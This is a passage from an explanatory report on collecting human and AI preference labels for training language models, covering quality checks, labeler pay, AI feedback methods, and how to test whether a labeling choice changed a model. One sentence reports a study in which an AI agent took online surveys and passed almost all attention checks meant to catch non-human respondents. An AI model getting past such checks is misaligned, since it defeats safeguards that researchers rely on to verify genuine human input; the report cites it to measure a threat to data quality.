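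The reason for the first property is that a labeler who disagrees with the expected answer may just have different taste. If 60% of careful people would choose the expected answer, then on 20 questions a careful labeler gets 12 right on average and someone who guesses gets 10. Nobody could tell them apart. If 95% would choose it, the averages are 19 and 10. Suppose a labeler needs 16 right to pass:

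| How often the labeler pays attention | Average score out of 20 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 19 | over 99% |
| On half of the items | 14.5 | 32% |
| Never | 10 | under 1% |

Twenty questions are enough to catch someone who always guesses, but nearly a third of the people who guess half the time would pass. That much guessing is enough to produce the 25% of flipped labels in the earlier example.

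The second property matters because labelers who recognize a test question can be careful on that question only. Surveys often check whether people are reading by including an instruction such as "select the third option", which experienced participants recognize as a test. In an experiment on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, Liu and colleagues found that golden questions chosen from preference data revealed people's behavior better than these instructions did. They used a reward model to help find the questions.

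A question that nearly everyone gets right tests attention, not skill. A labeler could answer 20 out of 20 correctly without knowing that warfarin and ibuprofen interact. For work that depends on expertise, the laboratory also needs some items with realistic errors planted by an expert, even though a careful labeler may fail a few of them.

### Second opinions and expert review

Many laboratories also have a second labeler judge some of the items. Doing this for a tenth of the items adds about 10% to the cost and gives an estimate of random error, but it has the blind spot described above and doesn't show which labeler was wrong when the two disagree.

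The usual alternative is to have an expert check a sample of each person's work. *How Humans Help LLMs* accepts that this is the industry's standard method but argues that it works badly for preferences, because a careful labeler may simply disagree with the expert. Suppose careful people split 60 to 40 between two answers. A careful labeler and a careful expert then agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while a labeler who guesses agrees with the expert 50% of the time. The expert would have to review about 2,500 items to clearly distinguish that two-point difference from chance. If careful people split 90 to 10, the careful labeler agrees with the expert 82% of the time, the guesser still agrees 50% of the time, and about ten items are enough.

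The researchers instead propose checking whether labelers are consistent with themselves, for example by showing them the same pair again a few days later. If their opinions are stable, careful labelers will make the same choice nearly every time, whatever their taste, while those who guess will do so half the time.

Checking whether labelers give the same answer when asked again doesn't require an expert, and it wouldn't penalize someone for unusual taste in jokes. But a labeler who always picks the longer answer without reading it would pass, and careful labelers might fail because they sometimes change their minds, especially when two answers are about equally good. Expert review is still the better check for facts, because the objection to it applies only where careful people can reasonably disagree.

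### Paying for careful work

Checking can also change how people work if their pay depends on the results. Both papers on monitoring, written by much the same team, model this as a game. The company can't see how much effort a labeler makes, only the results of n checks, and it announces in advance how these will affect pay. The labeler then chooses how hard to work, weighing the expected money against the effort.

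The researchers calculate how much less the company gets from this arrangement than it would if it could see effort directly. With a fixed bonus for passing a test, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. When pay rises steadily with the score, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and Liu and colleagues prove that no other contract can make it shrink faster. Going from 10 checks to 40 would cut the shortfall to about 40% of its size with the fixed bonus and to 25% with the steadily rising pay.

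The bonus does worse because labelers can choose any level of effort. If they could only work or guess, a test with a modest number of questions would separate the workers from the guessers almost perfectly. The table of test scores suggests that a labeler who puts in slightly less effort than the company wants is much harder to detect. A pass mark also gives labelers no reward for scoring above it.

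These results describe an idealized labeler and many checks, so they don't predict how real people will respond. Older experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk give some support for linking pay to quality. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that higher rates led people to do more tasks but not better work. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found in 2015 that bonuses for good work improved quality on tasks where extra effort helps, such as proofreading. Those tasks were much simpler than comparing two medical answers.

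Incentives can also do harm. If a vendor pays a bonus for matching the majority, labelers have a reason to choose what they think others will choose. That may be what a laboratory wants when it is applying its own policy, but when it wants to learn how labelers disagree, the bonus removes that information.

### Labelers who use AI to do the work

Labelers can use a chatbot to finish a demonstration in seconds. To measure how common this is, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts, recorded whether they typed or pasted their text, and trained a classifier to recognize ChatGPT's summaries. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample had fewer than 50 summaries, and the rate could be quite different for other work because chatbots make summarizing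 especially easy.

In a larger follow-up, some of the same researchers estimated that about 30% of people on Prolific used a language model for a similar task. Asking people not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this share by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another. A strict ban can still make the work less informative, because summaries contained less of the essential information when the researchers asked people not to use AI.

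In a 2025 study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34% of Prolific participants said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. This figure is self-reported, so it may be too low. None of these studies measured professionals working for data vendors. Vendors don't seem to have published comparable figures, although they are in the best position to collect them.

Undisclosed AI use by labelers matters even when the text is good. A laboratory pays people for demonstrations to get knowledge or a style that its model lacks. If a labeler pastes in a chatbot's answer, the laboratory has paid expert rates for the output of a model it could have used itself.

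The effect on comparisons is harder to see, because AI use can make the labels look better by raising agreement. Consider the team whose members are each right 75% of the time and agree on 62.5% of items. Suppose each member lets the same chatbot, which is also right 75% of the time, decide 40% of the items. For 16% of items, both labels then come from the chatbot and always match. Agreement rises to 68.5%, but the labels are no more accurate, and some of the team's independent errors have become shared ones.

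Hidden test questions may not catch labelers who use chatbots, because a good chatbot will usually get right the questions that nearly every careful person gets right. Westwood showed in 2025 that an AI agent could take online surveys on its own and pass 99.8% of their attention checks. Recording keystrokes catches labelers who paste a chatbot's answer, but not those who retype it or only ask the chatbot which of two replies is better. Watching the whole screen would catch more of them but would reduce labelers' privacy.

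### Working conditions and the quality of labels

Labelers often say that their conditions make good work difficult. One told the Guardian's Varsha Bansal in 2025 that the time allowed for rating a response from Google's AI had dropped from 30 minutes to 15, although each task involved reading and checking about 500 words. Liu and colleagues quote a worker on Outlier who was surprised by the number of low-quality jobs and complained that others had tried to cheat the system. Bianet describes even highly qualified workers as expendable.

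Labelers also commonly complain about unpaid training and unexplained quality scores, both of which might affect the data. People who aren't paid to read the instructions have a reason to skim them. A labeler whose score drops without explanation can't correct the mistake, and may start choosing whatever seems least likely to attract a reviewer's attention. These are inferences from testimony, however, and workers who talk to journalists may have had worse experiences than most.

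There are fewer measurements of how pay and time limits affect labelers' work. De Langis and colleagues observed skimming among labelers paid a fixed fee, and Wen and colleagues found that evaluators working under a time limit made many mistakes. Neither study varied the pay or the time limit to measure its effect.

Labeling work can end suddenly. Scale AI ended Remotasks' work in Nigeria, and xAI laid off about 500 labelers in 2025. When a project ends this way, the laboratory loses people who have learned its instructions and has to calibrate their replacements. The replacements may also have different habits, so a model's later training data could differ from its earlier data even if the instructions stay the same. Chooi looked for such a change in Llama after the closure in Nigeria, but the result was inconclusive.

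A vendor could measure most of these effects with tools it already has. It could randomly assign labelers to a 15-minute or 30-minute limit, or to paid or unpaid training, and compare their scores on the same hidden questions. With 500 labelers per group answering 20 questions each, it would detect a difference of about two percentage points. The test would cost little more than the extra time.

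## Dividing the labeling between people and AI models

A labeler who secretly uses a chatbot spoils the data a laboratory paid for, but a laboratory can also openly choose to have a language model label the data. Such labels are called AI feedback. According to Lambert, many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human preference data. The balance between human and AI labels used to train the latest models is unknown.

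There are four main ways to divide the work, and a laboratory can combine them:

- A model labels everything by following written principles.
- A model labels most items after seeing similar ones that people have labeled.
- People do the labeling, with help from a model.
- A model labels the items it is confident about, and people label the rest.

### Labels from written principles

The first approach, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, used no human labels for harm. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests without the evasive answers of earlier models. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke bad behavior. The model criticized each of its answers using a randomly chosen principle, then rewrote it. When asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, it first recommended an app, then criticized this as an invasion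 of privacy, and finally advised against hacking the network. The researchers collected four successive revisions per prompt and fine-tuned a pretrained model on them, along with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each of 182,831 provocative prompts. The researchers gave another model both answers and a principle, asked it to choose A or B, and recorded the probability it gave to each letter. They added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and then proceeded as in ordinary RLHF.

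Recording the judge's probabilities worked much better than recording only the response it chose. But when the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it became almost certain of every choice, and the assistant trained on its labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers fixed this by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 99% corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6 and a label of 60% to a gap of only 0.41, so the limit kept the judge's overconfidence from producing huge rewards.

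Crowd workers who were told to prefer engaged responses over evasive ones found the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm. A laboratory can also change its policy without collecting human labels again, as it can with OpenAI's rule-based rewards. People still wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts and all of the principles, and they provided all of the helpfulness labels.

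### Labels guided by human examples

A principle can't cover every case, so a laboratory can also show the AI judge how people decided similar ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used this approach to clean up 40 million comparisons from public datasets, many of which had unreliable labels. The first stage was a cycle that they repeated eight times:

1. Language models write notes on each comparison. The notes cover the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice is, what a good answer needs, and how to judge this particular pair.
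2. People label a small share of the comparisons using these notes, a search engine and AI tools. They must look up facts and have code run, and they make the final decision themselves. The result is the "gold" data.
3. The researchers train a reward model on AI-labeled "silver" data and test it on the gold data. They then look for unlabeled comparisons that resemble the ones it found difficult. If the reward model gives the right answer a probability p above one half, they fetch 8 × (1 − p) similar comparisons, rounded up. That means four at 60% and one at 90%. If it picks the wrong answer, they fetch eight.
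4. Several language models label the new comparisons after seeing up to eight similar gold ones. Their combined verdicts join the silver data.

The second stage needed no further human work. The best reward model from the first stage checked the existing labels on the remaining comparisons, and language models judged the comparisons where its choice differed from the label. A second reward model, trained only on gold data, also checked the labels. About 26 million comparisons passed these checks. The researchers also reversed the winner in comparisons they had discarded. Adding these reversed comparisons raised their best reward model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. People who checked samples agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones.

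Fewer than 20 labelers worked on the project over about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. That implies roughly 100,000 human labels, or one for every 400 comparisons in the collection. The paper reports only that people fully checked fewer than 500,000 comparisons.

### What the human labels added

Liu and colleagues tested the value of this human work during the first cycle. They started from a reward model with an average score of 71.0 and added data that people had labeled in one of three ways:

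| What labelers had | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 points |
| The same, plus AI-written notes on how to judge the pair | 1.1 points |
| The same, plus search and AI tools | 3.2 points |

In a separate experiment, AI labels alone added 0.1 points, while human labels added 2.3. Giving the AI judges similar gold examples improved on AI labels alone by 0.9 points.

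People working without help were therefore hardly more useful than the AI judges. The gain of 0.4 points could also be chance, because each row of the table used a different batch of comparisons, and reward models trained on these batches before the experiment had differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 3.2 points is much less likely to be chance, but it came from people and AI tools together, so it doesn't show the value of human judgment alone.

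The difference grew as the cycle continued. After eight rounds, the reward model trained with human guidance scored 79.0, while one trained on data that only AI models had labeled and filtered scored 74.2.

All of these scores measure how accurately a reward model picks the better answer, not how an assistant trained with it behaves. Assistants trained with the researchers' finished reward models did better than assistants trained with older ones, but the researchers didn't train a separate assistant for each labeling method. Most of the benchmarks also include labels from AI models or automatic checks, so a reward model could score higher by agreeing with AI.

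The AI judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models at scale. Better judges would probably close part of the gap, especially on questions with a checkable answer. A vote among the judges already beat the best reward model on a test of correctness, 89.6 to 87.2, but lost to it on a test of people's preferences, 75.7 to 79.8.

### Sending the hard cases to people

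A laboratory can save limited human labeling time for the items that AI is likely to get wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label a whole dataset and trained a reward model on those labels. Where the reward model's prediction differed from a label it had been trained on, the label was probably wrong or the item difficult. The researchers replaced some of these labels with human ones, retrained the reward model, and repeated the process.

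They then used DPO to train a small model on each set of labels. The table shows how often each trained model beat the model it started from, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge:

| Labels used for training | Anthropic's comparisons | Summaries of Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with 6–7% human labels on random items | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, with 6–7% human labels on hard items | 58.1% | 62.3% |
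| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

This is better evidence than reward-model accuracy because it comes from testing trained assistants. On Anthropic's data, AI labels alone brought no improvement, and a few human labels helped much more when people labeled hard items instead of random ones.

It is less clear that the method beats labeling everything by hand, because a model had changed some of the "human" labels. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on the public labels, reversed those it disagreed with (25% of Anthropic's and 20% of the Reddit ones), and treated the result as the truth. The reversals may have fixed real mistakes, since 25% is close to the error rate that the earlier rechecks of Anthropic's data suggest. But labels changed to match one reward model's predictions are easier for another to predict, so the method would probably benefit less from real labelers.

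Google DeepMind tested a similar division of labor on fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI model with web search checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The model checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence score was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

| Who checked the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
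| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people taking over at 62% confidence or less | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, they were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff after seeing the results, so the gain from sending these sentences to people may be slightly overstated. They also didn't train a model on these ratings.

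Routing by confidence misses confident mistakes. If the AI judge is wrongly sure that taking ibuprofen with food removes the risk of bleeding, the pharmacist will never see that answer. A laboratory should therefore also send people a random sample of the items the AI was confident about.

Having people label a random sample can also help correct the AI labels. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 comparisons. On a random 1,000 of these that people also label, the judge again picks the longer answer 70% of the time, but people pick it only 58% of the time. The judge's preference for longer answers is therefore about 12 percentage points too high, and the laboratory can adjust for this across the whole dataset. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops a correction for preference training that combines a small set of human labels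 with a larger set of AI labels, and reports better results than mixing the two without the correction.

### Helping labelers without steering them

Jain and colleagues also tested which parts of the AI's work labelers should see. On the difficult sentences, showing only search results and quotations worked best. This raised labelers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right and did not significantly lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, labelers did significantly worse than they did alone.

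With practice, labelers' accuracy without assistance rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and the evidence stopped helping them. Showing them the full output, with a verdict and a confidence score, now made them less accurate on the difficult sentences. A laboratory that gives its labelers an AI assistant should keep testing whether they still need it.

Given these results, some of the labelers of Skywork's gold data may have relied too heavily on a model's opinion, because they saw AI-written guidance for each comparison and could consult AI tools. Liu and colleagues did not test for this, although they acknowledge that fixed guidance may miss minority preferences.

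### Asking a model to judge as a group would

AI labels are especially tempting when a laboratory wants the opinion of a group it can't easily recruit. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of each group. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average judgment of three to five women.

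A model can estimate a group's opinion better than a handful of people can and still be far off, because small samples are imprecise. Suppose 60% of a group would call a comment toxic, and each person answers only yes or no. The average of k people's answers then typically misses the true share by √(0.24/k), which is 28 percentage points with three people, 22 with five and 7 with fifty. Asking the model again helps little because it makes nearly the same error each time. Amin and colleagues themselves say that people remain necessary for narrow or under-represented groups.

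In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 models rate the politeness, intimacy or offensiveness of texts, and compared the ratings with those of 971 people. When the models weren't told whose view to take, their ratings were generally closest to those of White people and people with a college degree.

Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group should have corrected this. For instruction-tuned models, which have been through post-training, it made ratings less like those of Black participants. The loss was largest for offensiveness, where it was equivalent to moving about 30% of the ratings one point further away on a five-point scale. The table shows why, with the scale converted to run from 0 to 1:

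| Group | Group's offensiveness ratings, compared with everyone's | Change when models answered as that group |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.052 higher | 0.080 higher |
| White | 0.018 lower | 0.026 lower |
| Asian | 0.003 lower | 0.010 higher |
| Women | 0.003 higher | 0.039 higher |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black participants and produced a difference for women that did not exist. A laboratory that used such a model as a judge to include minority views would get stereotypes of those views.

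Pretrained versions of the same models didn't have this problem, and demographic instructions made them more accurate for every group. Something in post-training therefore seems to cause it, though the study doesn't show which data. The study also measured only the judges, so any claim about how far their errors would carry over to a model trained on their labels is an inference.

### Inheriting another company's labelers

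A developer that trains on another model's answers or judgments inherits choices made by labelers it didn't hire, under instructions it may never have seen. The effects of those choices could build up. In the earlier example, the share of answers with a sympathetic opening rose from 10% to 45%. Suppose a second developer fine-tunes a new model on those answers, so it also starts at 45%. The developer then trains it with the first model as a judge, which picks sympathetic openings 55% of the time, as the original labelers did. With the same β of 0.1, the share rises to 86%, even though the second developer never asked anyone about sympathy.

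More than 99% of Skywork's full collection includes prompts or answers written by language models. The AI judges included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, and versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Although the project had fewer than 20 labelers, its reward model has therefore probably learned some preferences of people who worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nobody has traced which preferences it learned from them.

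Constitutional AI also depends on human labelers in this way, but to a lesser degree. When the judge reasoned step by step, it was a model already trained on human helpfulness labels, so those labelers may have influenced its judgments about harm.

Inherited judgments can still be useful. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of dozens of public datasets, including the largely AI-labeled preference data for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, which specialists labeled.

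| Training data | Average score | Predicting people's preferences | Judging correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (8B version) | 68.7 | 63.9 | 61.4 |
| HelpSteer3 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 59.6 |

The datasets differ in size and prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using people or AI as labelers. The results do suggest that a small developer can train a respectable reward model on judgments collected by others. But the developer can't ask the original labelers what they meant, or correct their instructions when the model behaves oddly.

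### Low cost and shared mistakes

The savings from AI labels can be large. In an example budget, Liu and colleagues assume that a human-checked comparison costs 50 cents, an AI label guided by human examples 5 cents, and automatic filtering 1 cent. With $50,000, a laboratory could buy either 100,000 human labels or a mix of 50,000 human labels, 250,000 guided AI labels and 1.25 million filtered comparisons. In Liu and colleagues' own project, human labels cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents each, but some of the researchers labeled without pay. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained writers $7.50 per label, and at that rate half the budget would buy only about 3,300 human labels.

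AI labels are also more consistent. On 300 comparisons in *TaP* (2025), AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, and people close to 80%. If the judges' errors were independent, 90% agreement would mean that each was right about 95% of the time. But models learn from much of the same text, and sometimes from one another's answers, so they are likely to share errors. When Liu and colleagues had AI judges relabel the gold data without human examples, the judges matched only 75% of the labels on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. People without AI tools matched 81% and 76%. The two studies used different data, but shared errors would explain why AI judges agreed with one another much more often than with careful labelers.

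Finding these errors requires labels from people who don't depend on the same models, just as finding a mistake shared by a team of labelers requires labels from outside the team. But the most useful human labels in Skywork's experiments came from people using AI tools. The fact-checking results suggest a compromise, which is to show labelers sources and search results but hide the model's verdict until they have recorded their own.

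## Testing whether a data choice changed the model

A laboratory choosing between two vendors, pools of labelers or sets of instructions can train a model on the data from each and compare the results. The comparison is useful only if the two models are otherwise trained the same way.

### Changing one thing

1. Collect prompts that resemble what users ask, and have the current model write two answers to each. Both pools judge the same answers. Keep other prompts for the final test.
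2. Vary one choice. To compare vendors, give them the same instructions. To compare instructions, divide one vendor's labelers at random so that each person sees only one version.
3. Train both models from the same starting point, with the same settings and the same number of labels. Repeat this with several seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples.
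4. Have people who supplied none of the training labels judge the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Measure the quality the laboratory wants to improve and the likely side effects, such as longer answers, needless refusals and flattery.

In their work on Skywork, Liu and colleagues handled the second step differently by having the same labelers try every method, with a new batch each time so that they couldn't rely on memory.

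These precautions rule out the usual confounds, which are other differences that could explain the result. One model may do better because its pool of labelers supplied more labels, or because they judged prompts more like those in the test. A newer base model may write better whatever the labels. Evaluators who share one pool's taste may reward the habit the laboratory was worried about.

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had the last problem in *Elephant in the Room*. They trained language models with four reward models and found that the more accurate reward models mostly gave better results, but they judged those results by a reward model's scores. This is risky because, in their own checks, scores from one reward model, GPT-J, agreed poorly with people's.

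Repeated training runs are the part of the test that laboratories are most likely to skip, because they are expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used three random seeds on the same data to measure how much a model's biases change by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also reran one recipe with different seeds, and found roughly twice as much variation between runs as the usual error bars indicate, which cover only the choice of test questions.

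Collecting more judgments can't make up for having too few training runs. Suppose the win rate between models trained on the two pools' data typically shifts by 2 percentage points from one pair of seeds to the next. A single pair of models then leaves an uncertainty of 2 points even after a million judgments, while averaging over five pairs reduces it to 2/√5, or about 0.9 points.

### How many comparisons are enough

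If two models are equally good and evaluators compare them n times, the measured win rate typically misses 50% by 0.5/√n, its standard error. At the 5% significance level, a result has to be 1.96 standard errors from 50% to count as a real difference. To pass that mark 80% of the time (80% power), the true win rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total. If δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, then

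δ = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so n = (1.4/δ)²

A true win rate of 55% therefore takes (1.4/0.05)² = 784 comparisons to detect.

| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | For 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 260 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 52.4% | 3,400 | 4,600 |
| 51% | 20,000 | 26,000 |

Differences this small are common. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that 17.6% of the model pairs with at least 200 votes on Chatbot Arena were within 10 points of an even split. When a test finds no difference, the laboratory may have collected too few judgments to detect one.

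Lee suggests estimating δ from a trial of 30 to 100 judgments. A trial of that size can reveal a large difference, but a win rate of 56% in 50 judgments is compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 70%. It seems safer to decide what difference would be worth paying for and calculate the sample size from that. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a similar formula for benchmark scores.

### Why repeated judgments count for less

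The table assumes that the comparisons are independent. Ten judgments of the same two answers all depend on whatever is peculiar about that prompt, and ten judgments by one person all depend on that person's taste. If there are m judgments per prompt (or per person), and ρ is the correlation between them, then n judgments are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots name individuals, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a ρ of 0.258. Its 2,400 answers were therefore worth about 407. Even an unlimited number of answers to those prompts would be worth no more than 120/0.258, or 465.

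Juzek and Ward's standard error implies that their 4,039 ratings gave about as much information as 980 independent ones, far fewer than the 3,400 needed to reliably detect a 52.4% preference. A laboratory with money for more ratings should usually spend it on new prompts and new evaluators.

### Published comparisons of labeler pools

Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of two vendors from 2025 or 2026. The nearest studies compare groups of people. Ali and colleagues, for example, drew every group's ratings from the same set of answers and used an equal number from each group.

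In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether labelers who resemble the US population produce a better model. They drew a panel of 145 by lottery from the 1,394 people in PRISM with usable ratings, matching the panel to US adults on seven characteristics such as age, religion and education. They used DPO to train one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the panel's comparisons and another on everyone's. They also trained a third copy on everyone's comparisons, but weighted each person's according to their chance of being on a panel.

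The test used 3,000 questions from outside PRISM, based on 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write and vote on. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. Against the full pool's model, the panel's model won 61.8% of comparisons and the weighted pool's model won 52.0%.

Better representation probably doesn't explain most of the panel's lead. Sana and colleagues prove that weighting the full pool gives the same training objective as a panel does on average, yet weighting gained only 2 points. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model saw each of its 5,737 pairs of answers about 20 times, while the full pool's model saw each of its 57,750 pairs twice. The panel's conversations also differed, because PRISM's participants chose their own topics.

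The researchers checked the effect of extra training by retraining the panel's model for fewer steps. It still ranked first, though by slightly smaller margins. But they drew only one panel, and another 145 people might have given a different result. The weighted pool is the cleaner comparison because it uses the same pairs as the full pool. Its 95% interval, 50.6% to 53.4%, doesn't include variation between training runs, which could be as large as the 2-point gain.

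Varying the data in steps gives stronger evidence. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey answers instead of hired labelers. They chose questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They built 11 training sets, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% across the sets, and trained three base models on them with five combinations of methods.

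The models' opinions followed the mix of groups in the training data, which is hard to explain by anything but the data. On questions covered in training, the models leaned even further toward the larger group than the data did. On other questions the shift was smaller, and it mostly leveled off once one group supplied more than 70% of the answers. A test that only reuses the training topics could therefore overestimate the effect on the product.

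The training method affected this exaggeration more than the base model did, so a laboratory should run its test with the method it plans to use. When a model had already learned one party's opinions, DPO on evenly balanced data left its opinions almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning removed the lean. A laboratory that tests new labels on a model already trained on old ones could therefore wrongly conclude that the new labels make no difference.

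### Reward-model accuracy as a shortcut

A test that takes less compute is to train only a reward model on each pool's labels and see which one picks the better answer more often. *RewardBench 2* provides some support for this test. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers each model picked from 16 candidates.

The score was much less informative about the researchers' PPO runs, which started from a language model that scored 54.1:

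| Reward models | Benchmark score | Language model after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the language model, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Related, but trained only on an older Skywork dataset | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| From a different line of models | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

Choosing by benchmark score would have picked the wrong dataset here. Related reward models trained only on Skywork's data scored higher on the benchmark than those trained only on Tülu 3's, which got 60.0 at best. But Tülu 3's data produced better language models, probably because the PPO runs used Tülu 3's prompts. The benchmark was still useful for identifying very poor reward models, some of which the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed labels. Those that scored 42 or less produced language models that scored between 38.0 and 56.4.

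In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used each of nine reward models to select training pairs from the same 128,000 answers, then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set with DPO. Chatbot Arena users compared the models without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the original Llama model.

The best predictor of a model's final score was how accurately its reward model had predicted earlier Arena votes, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the final score. With only nine models, however, a correlation of 0.77 could easily reflect a true value anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95. Votes from Arena's users also determined both the reward models' accuracy and the final scores, so the users' shared taste may have raised the correlation.

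More recent results are less encouraging. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models, three times each. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, although the study used another reward model's scores as a proxy for the true quality of the answers.

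Their mathematical analysis of a simplified model suggests one reason. Training generally makes an answer more likely only if its reward is above the model's current average. Ranking a terrible answer above a merely bad one therefore does little harm, but the accuracy score counts it as a full error. Allowing for such errors usually improved the prediction, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons. The reward models' accuracy was again a poor predictor of how well the models trained with them performed, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.38. A measure that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 on HelpSteer3, so it may be a better predictor.

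### When a controlled test isn't possible

Outsiders can rarely run a controlled test on a company's data, and have to rely on weaker evidence. The table runs from the strongest kind to the weakest:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reward models trained on each pool's labels | Whether one pool's labels predict good answers better | Whether the language model would improve |
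| A pretrained model compared with its tuned version | Whether a habit arose in post-training | Which data or method caused it |
| Releases before and after a vendor change | Whether the habit changed at about the same time | The effect of everything else that changed |
| A survey of labelers | Whether they like the feature | Whether their preference reached a model |
| A company's account | What people with inside knowledge believe | How good their evidence is |

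Chooi's comparison of two Llama releases uses the before-and-after design. Juzek and Ward combined a comparison of pretrained and tuned models with a survey, which was sensible because each method covers a step that the other can't. A company's account is last only because outsiders can't check it. Meta's statement that vendors made a marked difference to Llama 2 may rest on a better experiment than any of the others, but Meta didn't publish the experiment.

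### A pilot with two pools and 2,000 prompts

Suppose a laboratory wants fewer serious mistakes in answers about medicines. It can pay pharmacists $10 per comparison or general workers $2.50. Both pools compare the same two answers to each of 2,000 prompts. Each pool has 40 people who label 50 prompts apiece, so each person supplies 2.5% of their pool's labels. The pharmacists' labels cost $20,000 and the general workers' cost $5,000.

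Before training anything, the laboratory should compare how often each pool picks the longer answer, the more cautious answer, and the correct answer where an outside expert has planted an error. The agreement rate between the pools isn't enough, because it would barely show that one pool picks the longer answer 55% of the time and the other 50%.

The laboratory then trains five models on each pool's labels, using the same five seeds for both pools, and tests them on 1,500 new prompts. Each pair of models with the same seed answers 300 of these. Clinicians from neither pool use reference works to check all 3,000 answers for serious errors. They don't say which answers they prefer, because they may share the pharmacists' taste for caveats. Instead, 150 ordinary users each compare ten pairs of answers. The laboratory also measures length, flattery and refusals of safe requests, and repeats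 the main checks on non-medical prompts.

The laboratory sets its limits before it sees any results, and chooses the pharmacists only if the whole 95% interval for each measure is within the limit. These invented results would justify choosing them:

| Measure | Pharmacists' models | General workers' models | 95% interval | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a serious error | 8% | 12% | 1.5 to 6.5 points fewer | At least 1 point fewer |
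| Users' choices | 51% | 49% | 48% to 54% for the pharmacists' models | At least 45% |
| Safe requests refused | 3% | 2% | 0.3 points fewer to 2.3 more | At most 3 points more |

The intervals allow for chance differences between seeds as well as the limited number of prompts. If the pharmacists' models had made serious errors in 10% of answers instead of 8%, the interval would have run from about 4.6 points fewer serious errors to 0.6 points more. The laboratory would then need a larger test before paying four times as much per label.

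Comparing equal amounts of data shows whose labels are better, but not whose are better value. The same $20,000 would pay four general workers to judge every prompt. The laboratory should therefore train a third set of models on those judgments, and choose the pharmacists only if the models trained on their labels make fewer serious errors than both other sets.
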